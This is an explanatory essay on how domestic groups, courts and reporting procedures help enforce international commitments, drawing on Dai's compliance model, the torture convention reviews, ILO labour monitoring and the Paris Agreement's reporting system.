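# Domestic groups as enforcers of international commitments, from human rights and climate to AI safety

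## International commitments and the weakness of enforcement between states

An international commitment is a public promise by a state, or by a company at an intergovernmental meeting, to act in a stated way. Governments have promised one another not to torture prisoners, to lower tariffs, to scrap missiles, to cut greenhouse gas emissions and, since 2023, to cooperate on the safety of artificial intelligence. No international police force enforces these promises, and governments rarely punish each other for breaking them. Many scholars therefore look for enforcement inside the country that made the promise, by its courts, campaign groups, legislators, voters and companies. Some of these have both a reason and a means to hold their own government to its word. How much they can do depends on exactly what the government has promised and how much enforcement other governments leave undone.

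### From signature to national law

Some international commitments, such as treaties, are legally binding. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for making and interpreting treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. Summit declarations and targets that a government sets for itself and announces are usually non-binding, meaning that they create no duty under international law. A single document can contain both kinds of commitment, so lawyers look closely at the verbs. "Shall" normally marks a duty and "should" a recommendation.

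Signing a treaty does not usually make a state a party to it. The state must also ratify the treaty, which means formally agreeing to be legally bound by it. The *Paris Agreement*, for example, was adopted in 2015 under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Governments could sign it in New York from April 2016 to April 2017, but it could take effect only after at least 55 parties, together accounting for at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions, had ratified it or taken an equivalent step.

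After signing a treaty, a government often has to win approval at home before ratifying it. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Beth Simmons (2009) describes requirements that range from a decision by the executive alone, through a simple or enlarged majority in the legislature, to a national referendum. A leader who uses political capital on a difficult vote gives other governments some evidence of being serious. But this happens before the treaty binds anyone, so it helps distinguish willing governments from unwilling ones without reducing their temptation to break the treaty later. To change what a government does after ratification, someone has to impose consequences for breaches.

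A state that ratifies a treaty is bound towards the other parties, but its own courts may not be able to apply the treaty. In a monist system, such as that of the Netherlands, a ratified treaty becomes part of national law without further legislation, and courts can apply the provisions that are precise enough to give people rights. In a dualist system, such as that of the United Kingdom, a treaty creates no rights in the national courts until parliament passes a statute. The United Kingdom ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1951, but people could not bring a claim under it in a British court until the Human Rights Act 1998 took effect in 2000. Some countries, such as the United States, combine the two systems. The US constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts decline to apply many of them until Congress has legislated. A Dutch litigant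 may therefore have a claim under a treaty that at first gives a British campaigner little more than a reason to demand a statute. A legislature can also pass a statute that turns a promise that is not legally binding between states into national law.

### Compliance and treaty effect

Compliance is behaviour that matches what a government promised, whatever the reason for it. The treaty effect is the change that the commitment caused. Suppose a country has already cut its emissions by 20 per cent because its coal plants could not compete with gas, and it then signs a treaty that requires a 20 per cent cut. The country complies fully, but the treaty has no effect. A treaty can also have an effect without compliance. If a government promises a 40 per cent cut, delivers 30 per cent and would otherwise have managed 10 per cent, it has failed to comply, but the treaty has still increased its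 cut by 20 percentage points.

Much of the optimism about international law once rested on compliance rates. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the leading figures of the managerial school, held that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. They attributed most violations to vague wording, weak administration or economic and social changes that nobody could control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but disputed the inference that enforcement matters little. They imagined a school board member who hears about as many wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by three quarters, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music, just as states may comply without much enforcement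 because their treaties require little of them.

States choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that governments promise what they find easy. Downs and colleagues proposed looking instead at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They judged the 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, to be shallow. They cited economists who thought it codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and added that most of the cuts came before ratification. The timing seems to be weaker evidence than it looks, because manufacturers who expect a treaty may cut early in response. Nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggested estimating it from the trend before signature or from conditions at signature. They conceded that both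 estimates are crude.

Research on human rights faces the same difficulty. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) used data on 166 countries to examine separately whether governments do what their treaties require and whether they behave better than they would have without ratifying. A simple comparison of ratifiers with non-ratifiers answers only the first question, because governments that already behave well may ratify since they would not have to change anything, and abusive ones may ratify to deflect criticism.

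### Why states seldom punish each other

Enforcement between states comes most naturally in trade. If Canada shuts out American goods in breach of a trade agreement, American exporters lose sales, and the United States can shut out Canadian goods in return. Simmons calls such agreements self-enforcing, meaning that each side complies because it would lose more from their collapse than it could gain by cheating.

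The condition for this is easy to write down. Let *g* be what a government gains by cheating for one period, *l* what it loses in each period of retaliation, and *δ* a number between 0 and 1 for the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. A threat to retaliate for *T* periods deters cheating only if

*g* ≤ *l* (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ).

Downs and colleagues used an invented example with *δ* at 0.95 and tariffs that would stand at 100 per cent without a treaty. Two periods of retaliation were enough to sustain an agreement that lowered tariffs by 5 per cent. As the cuts deepened, however, the temptation to cheat grew faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The particular figures matter little, but the same relation holds for other agreements in which each side is tempted to cheat.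 The more a treaty requires, the more punishment is needed to sustain it.

Trade rules became easier to enforce as governments took on deeper commitments in the 1990s. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the losing government could veto a ruling against it, and members used sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced that system in 1995, retaliation goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper commitments without this change. Yet enforcement still depends on the consent of powerful members. In *Domestic Politics and International Organizations*, Bowen, Broz and Schneider (2025) wrote early that year that the United States had begun obstructing appointments to the WTO's dispute settlement system in 2016 and was still paralysing the organisation.

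Retaliation in kind makes no sense for human rights. No government will respond to the torture of prisoners abroad by torturing its own. As Hathaway points out, what a state does to its own citizens does not directly harm other states, so they have little to retaliate for. Simmons mentions an exception, the flow of Haitian refugees to the United States in the early 1990s. But threatening to end the treaty would hardly deter a government that finds it a nuisance.

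Other states can still impose sanctions, withhold aid or criticise in public, but each of these measures has drawbacks for the state that takes it. A trade embargo hurts that state's own exporters. Public criticism may sour relations with an ally whose military bases or votes a government needs. The benefits go to people abroad and to every state that wants the rule to survive, including those that did nothing to enforce it. Each government therefore does best if another one enforces the rule, and when all of them reason this way, they enforce it very little.

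The enforcement that does exist between states tends to fall on weak ones. Simmons reports that in 2000 the 125 countries whose preferential trade agreements linked trade to human rights had an average national income of about 102 billion dollars, compared with 469 billion for the 44 countries without such a clause. Part of the gap may reflect the power of large economies to refuse these clauses in negotiations, but that also gives little reason to expect foreign governments to discipline a large economy.

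Simmons doubts that reputation does much to make governments keep their human rights commitments, even though a government that breaks its word should find fewer partners next time. Abuse takes place in police cells and prisons, where outsiders can seldom verify it. A trading partner also learns little about a government's reliability on tariffs from its treatment of detainees. Simmons draws on George Downs and Michael Jones, who concluded that reputation supports compliance most in trade and security and least in human rights and environmental regulation.

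Unlike human rights abuses, greenhouse gas emissions harm other countries, which gives their governments a selfish reason to want climate commitments kept. But retaliation in kind doesn't work, because a state that burned more coal to punish a laggard would hurt itself and every country that had kept its promise, while the laggard would suffer only a small share of the damage. Governments can use trade measures instead, and the best-known attempt is the European Union's charge on the carbon content of certain imports. But that charge depends on the carbon emitted in making the goods rather than on whether the exporting country's government has met its climate targets.

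### Pledge and review: the Paris Agreement

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for 37 industrialised states and the European Union, which had to bring emissions an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The Paris Agreement instead uses pledge and review, in which each party sets its own target and reports on its progress but faces no penalty for falling short. Each pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), consists of a climate target and a plan. In its 2021 NDC, the United States, then a party, pledged to bring net emissions 50 to 52 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. *Do Pledges Bind?* (Casler, Clark and Zucker 2024) describes this design as a gamble that public benchmarks, and criticism of those who miss them, would succeed where Kyoto's weak enforcement had failed.

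The Paris Agreement is partly binding and partly voluntary. Each party is legally required to prepare, submit and maintain a nationally determined contribution (NDC), submit a new one every five years, and account for it. Each must also report its emissions and the information needed to track its progress, but it has no legal duty to reach the target in its NDC.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, issued a non-binding advisory opinion that applied an old distinction between two kinds of duty. A state breaches an obligation of result if the result does not come about. It breaches an obligation of conduct only if it fails to use the means at its disposal, whether or not it achieves the aim. Submitting a nationally determined contribution (NDC) is an obligation of result, while pursuing domestic measures to achieve it is an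 obligation of conduct. The judges described the latter as "not a guarantee" of success but a duty to make best efforts, assessed by a stringent standard.

The court also rejected several governments' argument that parties may write whatever they like into an NDC. Each new NDC must go beyond the last and reflect the party's highest possible ambition, and all of them together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A government can therefore break the law by setting too easy a target, even if it meets it, while missing a target is lawful if the government tried hard enough. It is unclear how anyone would prove that a particular country could have been more ambitious, since the court let the standard vary with a country's wealth, past emissions and circumstances.

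The Paris Agreement attaches no sanctions to these commitments. It provides for a compliance committee of experts, which under Article 15 must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" manner. New nationally determined contributions (NDCs) were due on 10 February 2025. On 27 March 2026, more than a year later, 55 parties had still not submitted one, according to the UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement* (2026), and the committee repeated its concern. By 10 July, 149 of 194 parties had submitted theirs (UNFCCC, *PAICC17 Meeting Report*, 2026). Twelve of the remaining governments had ignored the committee's repeated inquiries, and Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reported that they would be invited to its September meeting.

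Some of the late parties cited constraints, and a small administration may well struggle to produce a national climate plan on time, as the managerial school would expect. But the duty to submit a plan is among the easiest in the agreement to verify, and almost a quarter of the parties still had not submitted one seventeen months after the deadline.

Foreign governments mostly lack the motive to punish a broken promise, and the Paris committee lacks the power. The people with most at stake in a promise often live under the government that made it. Simmons observes that although states negotiate human rights treaties with each other, the treaties create stakeholders almost entirely at home. Casler and colleagues suspect that the main penalty for breaking climate pledges may come from a country's own voters. Such people may still not act, and a government may not give way if they do. This leaves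 the questions of who inside a country gains when the government keeps its word, and what they can do to it when it does not.

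## The domestic constituency model of compliance

A domestic compliance constituency is a group inside a country that gains if the government keeps an international commitment and has some means of pressing it to do so. One example is the constituency for a treaty against acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide from burning coal and oil reacts with moisture in the air. It might include forest owners, anglers whose lakes are losing their fish, and companies that make filters for power station chimneys. All of them lose if the government breaks its promise, and they can punish it with their votes, money or a press campaign.

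Public opinion at large is not the same as a domestic constituency. A poll may find that 70 per cent of people approve of a treaty, yet most of them may never learn whether the government has kept it, and few might change their vote if they did. A powerful lobby doesn't count either if it has no stake in the commitment. A farmers' union may be able to bring down a minister, but that power doesn't help detainees as long as farmers gain nothing from a ban on torture. Detainees gain more than anyone from the ban, but they have little political power and often cannot even vote.

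### Dai's argument

In *Why Comply?* (2005), Xinyuan Dai used a game-theoretic model to work out how domestic groups affect a government's decision to comply. Much earlier research on compliance had treated each country as a single player in a game against other countries.

The argument starts from the premise that some people in a country gain when their government breaks an international agreement and others lose, as Dai (2007) points out in *Compliance mechanisms*, a chapter of the book *International Institutions and National Policies*. If a government breaks an agreement to cut pollution, for example, an electricity company saves the price of a filter, while a forest owner downwind loses trees. So although cutting pollution often looks like a prisoner's dilemma between governments, in which each does better by cheating whatever the others do, the people within a country don't all have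 an interest in cheating.

Dai also assumes that governments want to stay in office. A government that is indifferent to a treaty will therefore keep it if breaking it would lose more support than it would win, and a government that signed in good faith may break it if doing so would win more support than it would lose.

A group's influence over such a government depends on its electoral leverage, meaning how much the government needs the group's support to stay in office. A small group in marginal seats may have more leverage than a large one that would vote for the governing party anyway. Money matters too. Bowen and colleagues note that some citizens have only their votes, while others can also work through organised interest groups, campaign donations or lobbying.

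The remaining premise concerns what Dai calls informational status, since leverage is of little use to a group that doesn't know what the government has done. The supporters and opponents of an environmental treaty seldom know equally much. An electricity company can find the cost of compliance in its own accounts, while a forest owner sees dying trees but may not know whose emissions are killing them or whether the government has done what it promised.

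Compliance then depends on the balance between the groups that gain from it and those that lose, given each group's leverage and information. Because this balance differs between countries, Dai can explain why parties to the same treaty comply to different degrees. Under this argument, international bodies can also affect compliance when they cannot punish anyone. In the book's conclusion, Dai describes their influence as indirect, working through the victims of non-compliance and through domestic politics. For instance, a public report on a country's emissions may give forest owners information that the government would prefer to keep from them.

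### A worked example

A simplified calculation, which is not Dai's own model, shows how a report could change a government's decision. Suppose a group's weight is its percentage of the electorate multiplied by the probability that its members notice how the government's decision affects them. The government complies if supporters of compliance outweigh opponents.

Supporters make up 30 per cent of voters, but breaches are hard to see, so they notice one with a probability of only 0.2. This gives them a weight of 30 × 0.2 = 6. Opponents make up 10 per cent and notice the cost of compliance with a probability of 0.9, which gives them a weight of 10 × 0.9 = 9. The government therefore breaks the treaty, even though supporters outnumber opponents three to one. An international body then publishes a report that raises the supporters' probability of noticing a breach to 0.5. Their weight rises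 to 15, and the government complies, although no voter has changed their mind about the treaty and no foreign government has made a threat.

The supporters outweigh the opponents only if their probability of noticing a breach is above 0.3. A report that raised this probability from 0.2 to 0.28 would not change the government's decision, and the government would comply without a report if the probability were already 0.4. The same report can therefore determine whether one country complies and have no effect on compliance in another. The example omits factors such as how strongly people feel and whether they vote on what they notice, and it assumes that every voter has the same influence.

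### Who notices a breach

The probabilities in the example depend partly on who detects treaty violations and who brings them to light, which Dai (2002) examined in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*. Dai borrowed an idea from Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz's work on how the US Congress controls government agencies. Congress avoids having to watch every agency by letting citizens and interest groups raise the alarm. Victims of a broken treaty can do something similar if they feel the effects and can tell who caused them. Whether their government passes on the complaint depends on whether it wants to protect them.

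These two conditions produce different monitoring arrangements in different fields:

| Field | Can victims easily detect a breach? | Does their own government want to expose it? | Who mainly monitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No, because states build them in secret | Yes | International inspectors |
| Trade | Yes, because companies lose sales | Usually | Companies and their governments |
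| Human rights | Yes, because victims suffer directly | No | Victims and campaign groups |
| Environment | Seldom, because the effect or its source is hard to see | Partly | Campaign groups |

In human rights, making abuse public is harder than detecting it. Two Nigerian lawyers founded the Civil Liberties Organization in 1987 to represent prisoners held for long periods without charge or trial. Its staff and volunteers visited 65 prisons, and the lawyers published a report that drew attention from the press and then from foreign human rights groups. The prisoners already knew how long they had been waiting for a trial, but they needed someone to collect that information and make it public.

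The people who do this work bear more of the burden than those who benefit from it. A victim who speaks out may suffer further abuse, and a company that documents a trade violation also helps its competitors. Dai argues that a few willing people are often enough. A government can take up an industry's case when only some of its firms lobby, and campaign groups gain members and income from the publicity. But Dai concedes that these groups ignore many countries and cases, and that they often care more about influencing people than about giving a complete account. A constituency that depends on them may hear a lot about some breaches and nothing about others.

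Governments also defend themselves against accusations of breaking international law. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, tested such defences in survey experiments on the American public and on foreign policy professionals around the world, using allegations of military aggression and human rights abuse. Respondents were less willing to punish an accused government after it denied the facts or pleaded special circumstances, but attacks on the law itself had no significant effect. A rebuttal from an international organisation fully cancelled the effect of a denial but only partly cancelled the effect of pleading special circumstances.

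The respondents were judging foreign governments, and people may treat excuses from their own government differently. But if excuses also work at home, a report achieves less than the worked example suggests. If more than two in five of the supporters who noticed the breach accept the government's excuse, the supporters' weight falls from 15 to below 9, and the government can break the treaty after all.

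Access to information may also affect which agreements domestic groups are willing to support. In *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, Boram Lee traced the positions of 32 American environmental groups on the environmental provisions of US trade agreements between 2002 and 2023. Groups with extensive ties to intergovernmental environmental bodies, which could inform them about violations, supported these provisions more consistently. The difference remained after Lee controlled for the groups' revenues, campaign donations and access to politicians. The Sierra Club, for instance, lobbied on an average of 96 bills a year from 2006 to 2020 but tended to oppose the deals. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which had closer ties to the international bodies concerned with illegal logging, was more supportive.

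Lee's results fit the idea that groups value a promise more when they can find out whether anyone is keeping it. They support Dai only indirectly, since they concern what groups want and not what governments then do. Groups that already favour international agreements may also be the ones that build such ties.

### The European acid rain regime

Dai illustrates the argument with sulphur pollution in Europe. The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution set no numerical targets, but 21 countries agreed in 1985 to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. According to the introduction to Dai's 2007 book, most had reported reaching the target by the deadline, and some reported much steeper cuts.

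They had reasons to cheat, since cutting sulphur was expensive in the short term and the wind carried much of the benefit across borders. The convention's monitoring programme measured only overall pollution and did not verify any country's cuts. Governments reported their own emissions, and Dai notes that the treaty organisation neither filled gaps in these reports nor corrected misleading figures, although campaign groups began checking the Greek and Soviet reports for inconsistencies. If fear of retaliation kept governments honest, one would expect the convention to have given them better information about who was cheating. The lack of such information makes pressure at home a more plausible reason for the cuts.

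The case is consistent with Dai's argument but does not prove it. Governments' own unverified reports are weak evidence that they complied, and even if they did, the treaty may have had little effect. West Germany adopted strict rules on air pollution in the early 1980s after widespread alarm about its dying forests, and it then pushed other countries to do more. Domestic pressure changed policy there, but it came before the 1985 promise and did not depend on it. Critics complained that the 30 per cent cut did little to limit the damage from acid rain, however well countries complied. A second sulphur protocol followed in 1994.

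Detlef Sprinz (1992), in *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors on the Regulation of Acid Rain in Europe*, compared reasons why some governments supported international rules and others resisted them. The exchange of pollution between countries explained little, while the cost of cutting emissions and access to the necessary technology were more closely associated with a government's support. Like Dai, Sprinz found that the important causes were domestic, but the results suggest a simpler rival explanation, that countries agreed to cut sulphur where they could do it cheaply.

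Sprinz studied support for regulation, not later compliance, so the findings do not contradict Dai's. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because electricity companies have less reason to oppose regulation when filters are cheap. A better test would compare countries with similar costs but environmental groups of different strength.

### Elections can push either way

The evidence is mixed on whether democracies comply better than dictatorships, as one might expect if governments comply because of pressure at home. Some researchers have found democracies more dependable in alliances, but Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued that they are less dependable. Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt found democracies less likely to comply with rulings under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization.

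*The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (Dai 2006) offers a reason for such conflicting results. Elections make politicians more accountable to domestic groups, but some of these groups favor compliance and others oppose it. Whether elections help or hurt compliance depends on which side has more leverage and better information.

The worked example can show both effects if the government has its own preference, with a weight of 2. If it prefers to comply, a ruler who need not fear the voters keeps the treaty. Before the report appears, however, an elected government breaks it, because the weights are 6 + 2 = 8 for compliance and 9 against. If the government prefers to cheat, the unelected ruler cheats, but an elected government complies once the report is out, because the weights are then 15 for compliance and 9 + 2 = 11 against.

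Industrial subsidies are a likely example of elections making compliance harder. If a government props up a steelworks in breach of trade rules, the workers and owners know what they would lose if it stopped. Taxpayers each lose a small sum and seldom notice. A close election in a steel-making district gives the government more reason to keep paying. Because domestic groups can push for compliance in some cases and against it in others, a study that only compares democracies with dictatorships could find no average difference even if these groups had strong effects.

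### When the losers mobilise too

In the worked example, the report changes only what supporters know, and opponents do nothing. Stephen Chaudoin questioned this assumption in a working paper that later appeared as *How Contestation Moderates the Effects of International Institutions*. People who profit from a breach have good reason to respond when somebody threatens to end it. In 2013 Duck of Minerva, a blog by political scientists, summarised the model behind the objection. An international institution decides whether to announce that a government is violating its commitments. A group that favours compliance and a group that opposes it then simultaneously choose how hard to mobilise. The chance that the government complies depends on the two groups' relative effort.

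An announcement matters most in this model when the two sides are about equally strong. A simpler rule than Chaudoin's helps show why. Suppose the chance of compliance equals the supporters' share of both sides' total effort, and an announcement leads supporters to increase their effort by half. If each side began with an effort of 10, the chance rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If supporters began with 1 against 10, it rises only from about 9 to 13 per cent, and if they began with 100 against 10, from about 91 to 94 per cent. If evenly matched opponents also increase their effort by half, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

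Chaudoin applied the argument to Kenya, where the International Criminal Court had charged two leading politicians, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, over their alleged roles on opposite sides of the violence that followed the 2007 election. The charges gave them a common interest in defying the court. They formed an alliance, and Kenyatta won the presidency in 2013. According to Duck of Minerva, in regions where support had been very strong or very weak, Kenyatta's estimated vote differed little from what polls before the charges suggested. In regions with moderate support, the charges seem to have lost him a considerable number of votes.

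The court thus appears to have swayed some voters while uniting its opponents. Polls from before the charges are an imperfect baseline, because much else can change during a campaign. Kenyatta and Ruto were also unusual losers from an international commitment, since they faced prison and each had a large following. A factory owner who has to buy a filter has less motive and fewer means to resist. Still, Chaudoin's objection requires only that the losers be able to increase their efforts, not that they be this powerful.

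A reader commenting on Duck of Minerva suggested a reply that Dai could make. Before a country joins an agreement, the people who profit from existing policy are usually well organised already, which is why the policy exists, while those who would gain from changing it are not. When a commitment gives both sides a reason to mobilise, the less organised side has much more room to increase its effort. In the worked example, opponents already notice the cost of compliance with a probability of 0.9, so even if the report raised this to 1, their weight would be only 10 against the supporters' 15.

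The blog's author answered that nobody fights as hard as possible for a policy that no one is challenging. That seems right, and opponents can recruit new members as well as inform existing ones. If they persuaded another 7 per cent of voters that compliance would cost them money, they would make up 17 per cent of the electorate, and with the same probability of 0.9 their weight would be 15.3, just enough to defeat the supporters. The reply to Chaudoin works only where the commitment adds more to the supporters' strength than the opponents can still add to their own, which probably varies a great deal between issues.

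### What would refute the model

The domestic constituency model cannot be refuted if each group's strength is inferred from the outcome, because whenever a government complies, one can conclude that the supporters of compliance were stronger. A fair test has to measure each group's leverage and information before looking at what the government did, and it should compare parties to the same treaty that face similar costs. The model would be wrong if governments with strong, well-informed supporters of compliance and weak opponents complied no better than governments in the reverse position.

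Dai's claim about international bodies needs a separate test, because domestic groups could affect compliance even if these bodies never changed the balance among those groups. The best test cases are countries where supporters and opponents of compliance are almost evenly matched. In these cases, a report would tell supporters about a breach they had not known of, and opponents would not respond. If governments repeatedly carried on as before, the reports would not be working as Dai proposes.

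The model would also be in doubt if governments regularly kept burdensome promises even though powerful domestic groups opposed them, no comparable group supported them, and no foreign government enforced them. Officials would then seem to be complying out of habit or respect for the law rather than because of domestic pressure.

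## Reporting to international bodies as a source of information for domestic groups

Much of the information about whether a government is keeping its promises comes from the government itself. Many treaties require each party to report periodically on what it has done to meet its commitments, and some have no stricter check. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Simmons and Creamer 2019) cites a count in which 86 of 224 arms control agreements went no further than self-reporting. Governments have an incentive to make themselves look good in these reports. If the reports still help people at home, it is mainly because campaign groups, experts and journalists make use of them.

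### A reporting cycle under the Convention against Torture

A state that ratifies the United Nations Convention against Torture must report to the Committee against Torture, a group of ten independent experts, within a year and every four years after that. The government describes its laws, prisons and investigations of alleged abuse. Even a flattering report can help a campaign group, because it puts the government's claims on record and the group can compare them with what prisoners say.

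Campaign groups can then send the committee their own accounts, known as shadow reports. After Ecuador reported in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence sent an account of ill-treatment in detention that did not match the government's, and the committee noted the discrepancy in its conclusions. Simmons and Creamer examined 49 reviews between 2007 and 2014 and found that the committee typically received more than five alternative accounts for each. Domestic organisations sent more of these than international ones did in all but two of those years.

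Next, the experts question a government delegation in public, which gives journalists a scheduled event to cover. Leading newspapers in 15 Latin American countries covered the review most in the year it took place, and they kept reporting the committee's recommendations the year after. Venezuela reported to the committee irregularly, and its newspapers almost ignored the committee until 2014, when one review led to 25 articles.

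The committee then publishes its recommendations, which are not legally binding but give campaigners an official benchmark. In May 2009, after Chilean groups raised the matter, the committee told Chile to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention. By September, President Michelle Bachelet had presented a bill that cited the recommendation, but it never passed the lower house. A group of deputies tried again in 2014, and a law passed in 2016, but without an article that would have ruled out amnesties for torturers and time limits on prosecuting them.

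In the next round, the government has to explain what it did about the previous recommendations. The committee advised Argentina in 2004 to set up a national body to inspect prisons, but the legislature did not pass a law to do so until 2012. When the Senate debated the bill that year, after a visit by a UN subcommittee, one senator urged colleagues to hurry because the subcommittee would be coming back.

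### Four ways a review could change conduct

In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), Creamer and Simmons distinguish four ways regular reporting and review may improve a government's conduct. The first is elite socialization, in which officials who repeatedly defend their country before foreign experts may come to accept those experts' standards. The second is learning and capacity building, as when a ministry starts collecting figures on deaths in custody because it has to report them, or hears how another country solved the same problem. The third is domestic mobilization, when campaign groups, journalists and opposition politicians use the review to press for change. The fourth is law development, in which successive recommendations make a vague duty more specific, so that a legislature or court can more easily tell whether the government has met it.

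Only domestic mobilization requires a constituency of the kind Dai describes, although law development gives such a constituency better material to use. Socialization and learning could reduce torture even in a country where nobody outside the ministry had heard of the committee. Evidence that reviews reduce torture therefore does not yet show that domestic groups are responsible for the reduction.

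### Does reporting reduce torture?

Measuring the effect of reviews has the same problem as measuring the effect of ratification, because willing states report more. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) found that whether a government submits its reports to the committee depends heavily on its commitment to human rights, its administrative capacity and what neighbouring countries do.

Simmons and Creamer tried to correct for this with data on 154 parties to the convention from 1988 to 2014. They first estimated how likely each country was to undergo a review in a given year, based on factors including its wealth, population, political institutions, earlier human rights record and history of reviews. They then gave more weight to countries whose history of reviews was unlikely. In a simplified version with a single year, a reviewed country would get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 if its chance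 of a review had been 80 per cent, and 1/0.2 = 5 if its chance had been 20 per cent. After this weighting, reviewed and unreviewed countries should look alike in everything the researchers measured.

The outcome was a score covering torture, killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single review raised the score two years later by an estimated 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero, but each additional review in a country's history raised it by about 0.235. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, while President Néstor Kirchner was purging the leadership of the army and police.

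Weighting cannot correct for things that nobody measured, such as a new minister's determination to stop torture. Simmons and Creamer calculated that the effect of an additional review would no longer be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if reviewed countries had an unmeasured advantage of more than about 0.1 units. That is less than half the estimated effect, so the margin is not large. In the study's favour, countries that never reported started with better scores than those that did, but were later overtaken. Reviews evidently don't attract only states that already behave well, but they may still attract governments that are about to improve.

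There is less evidence that domestic groups were involved. It comes mainly from Latin America, which Simmons and Creamer chose because its elections, campaign groups and fairly free press made mobilization plausible. They claim that the committee gave legislators in Chile, Argentina and Mexico recommendations to rally around, not that it caused the new laws there. They expect reviews to achieve much less in stable autocracies, where repression tends to outweigh the benefits of mobilizing. Local groups typically wrote two or three shadow reports about governments that tortured fairly regularly, but were reluctant to write about those that tortured systematically. The committee may therefore hear least from local groups in the countries where prisoners are in most danger.

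### Governments' reports and workers' complaints

The effect of a review may also depend on who supplies the information. Ma (2025), in *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*, compared two procedures at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. Both procedures cover the right to form unions and bargain collectively, and the ILO has little power to enforce the findings of either.

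Under one procedure, governments answer a questionnaire, usually every three years, about the main conventions they have ratified, and 20 jurists examine the answers. A government can choose which unions and employers' associations to consult before it replies, or consult none. The other procedure, created in 1951, lets unions, employers' associations and international organisations complain about any member state, whether or not it has ratified the relevant conventions. A committee then asks both sides for information and recommends remedies.

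Ma used data on 177 states from 1985 to 2012 and an index of 37 kinds of violation, 21 in law and 16 in practice. States that ratified the two main conventions on union rights, and so came under the jurists' review, improved their laws compared with similar states that had not ratified, but did not improve their treatment of workers. Reports on complaints preceded improvements in both law and practice. These gains were modest, and for a typical country over the whole period they were roughly equivalent to scrapping a rule that workers need official permission to join a union and stopping employers from hiring only non-members.

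Ma's explanation is that a government reporting on itself has most reason to make changes that reviewers can verify from a distance, such as passing a statute. A union can tell reviewers whether anyone applies the statute. Cambodia ratified both conventions in 1999, adopted decrees drafted by the ILO and by the mid-2000s had the most protective labour laws in its region. Yet in 2004 the ILO received a complaint about the murder of two Cambodian union leaders. The United States had tied Cambodia's textile quotas to labour standards, which gave the government a strong reason to reform its laws regardless of the ILO's review. Ma points out that Canada and Mexico made no comparable improvement after the North American Free Trade Agreement, which had labour provisions but no ILO monitoring. But these countries are very different from Cambodia, and the comparison does not rule out the effect of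 the quotas.

The statistical comparison has weaknesses too. Ma used ratification to measure exposure to the jurists' review, so the results do not separate the effect of the review from that of the treaty. Only 23 states came under this review during the period. The index of violations draws partly on the ILO's own reports. When Ma removed violations that only the ILO had documented, the effect of complaints on practice shrank and was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

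Still, the distinction helps reconcile the ILO results with those on torture. Ma groups the torture convention with the complaints procedure because the convention's committee also takes evidence from outsiders. If reviews work because of that evidence, they should affect practice under the torture convention but not under the ILO questionnaire.

A complaint can even reveal facts that nobody inside the country could safely publish. After China's violent crackdown on protests in 1989, an international confederation of trade unions complained to the ILO about the killing of workers. China had not ratified either of the ILO conventions at issue and called some of the ILO committee's requests unjustifiable, but by 1992 it had supplied the names of more than 100 labour activists and the charges against them. Human Rights Watch and the confederation, rather than groups inside China, obtained and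 used the list, which Ma says played an important part in the release of many activists.

Ma regards other member states as the most likely audience for ILO reports. In this view, unions supply the evidence and foreign governments apply much of the pressure. For the domestic constituency model, the study is therefore better evidence that domestic groups are useful informants than that they can force a government to comply.

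### The Paris transparency framework

Under the Paris Agreement's enhanced transparency framework, parties submit a biennial transparency report covering their emissions, progress towards their NDC target, policies, and the support they give or receive. Technical experts review the report, and other governments can question the party about it. Ma notes that the process relies mainly on what governments say about themselves. Based on the ILO evidence, that would make it better at changing laws than conduct.

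The first Biennial Transparency Reports were due at the end of 2024. *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) shows that two months later, 105 parties had filed and 90 reports were outstanding, all from a group made up mostly of developing countries. According to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), 105 parties had met the mandatory reporting requirements by July 2026 and 14 had not. Most of the rest are least developed countries or small island states, which may report when they choose.

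Public questioning is further behind. In June 2026, 37 parties took part in a session in Bonn, and the UNFCCC scheduled another 37 for November, which would leave 108 still to be questioned about their first reports. More than half of the parties will therefore reach the deadline for second reports, 31 December 2026, before other governments have questioned them in public about the first. Campaigners in those countries may have a report to use, but not the kind of hearing that drew journalists to the torture reviews.

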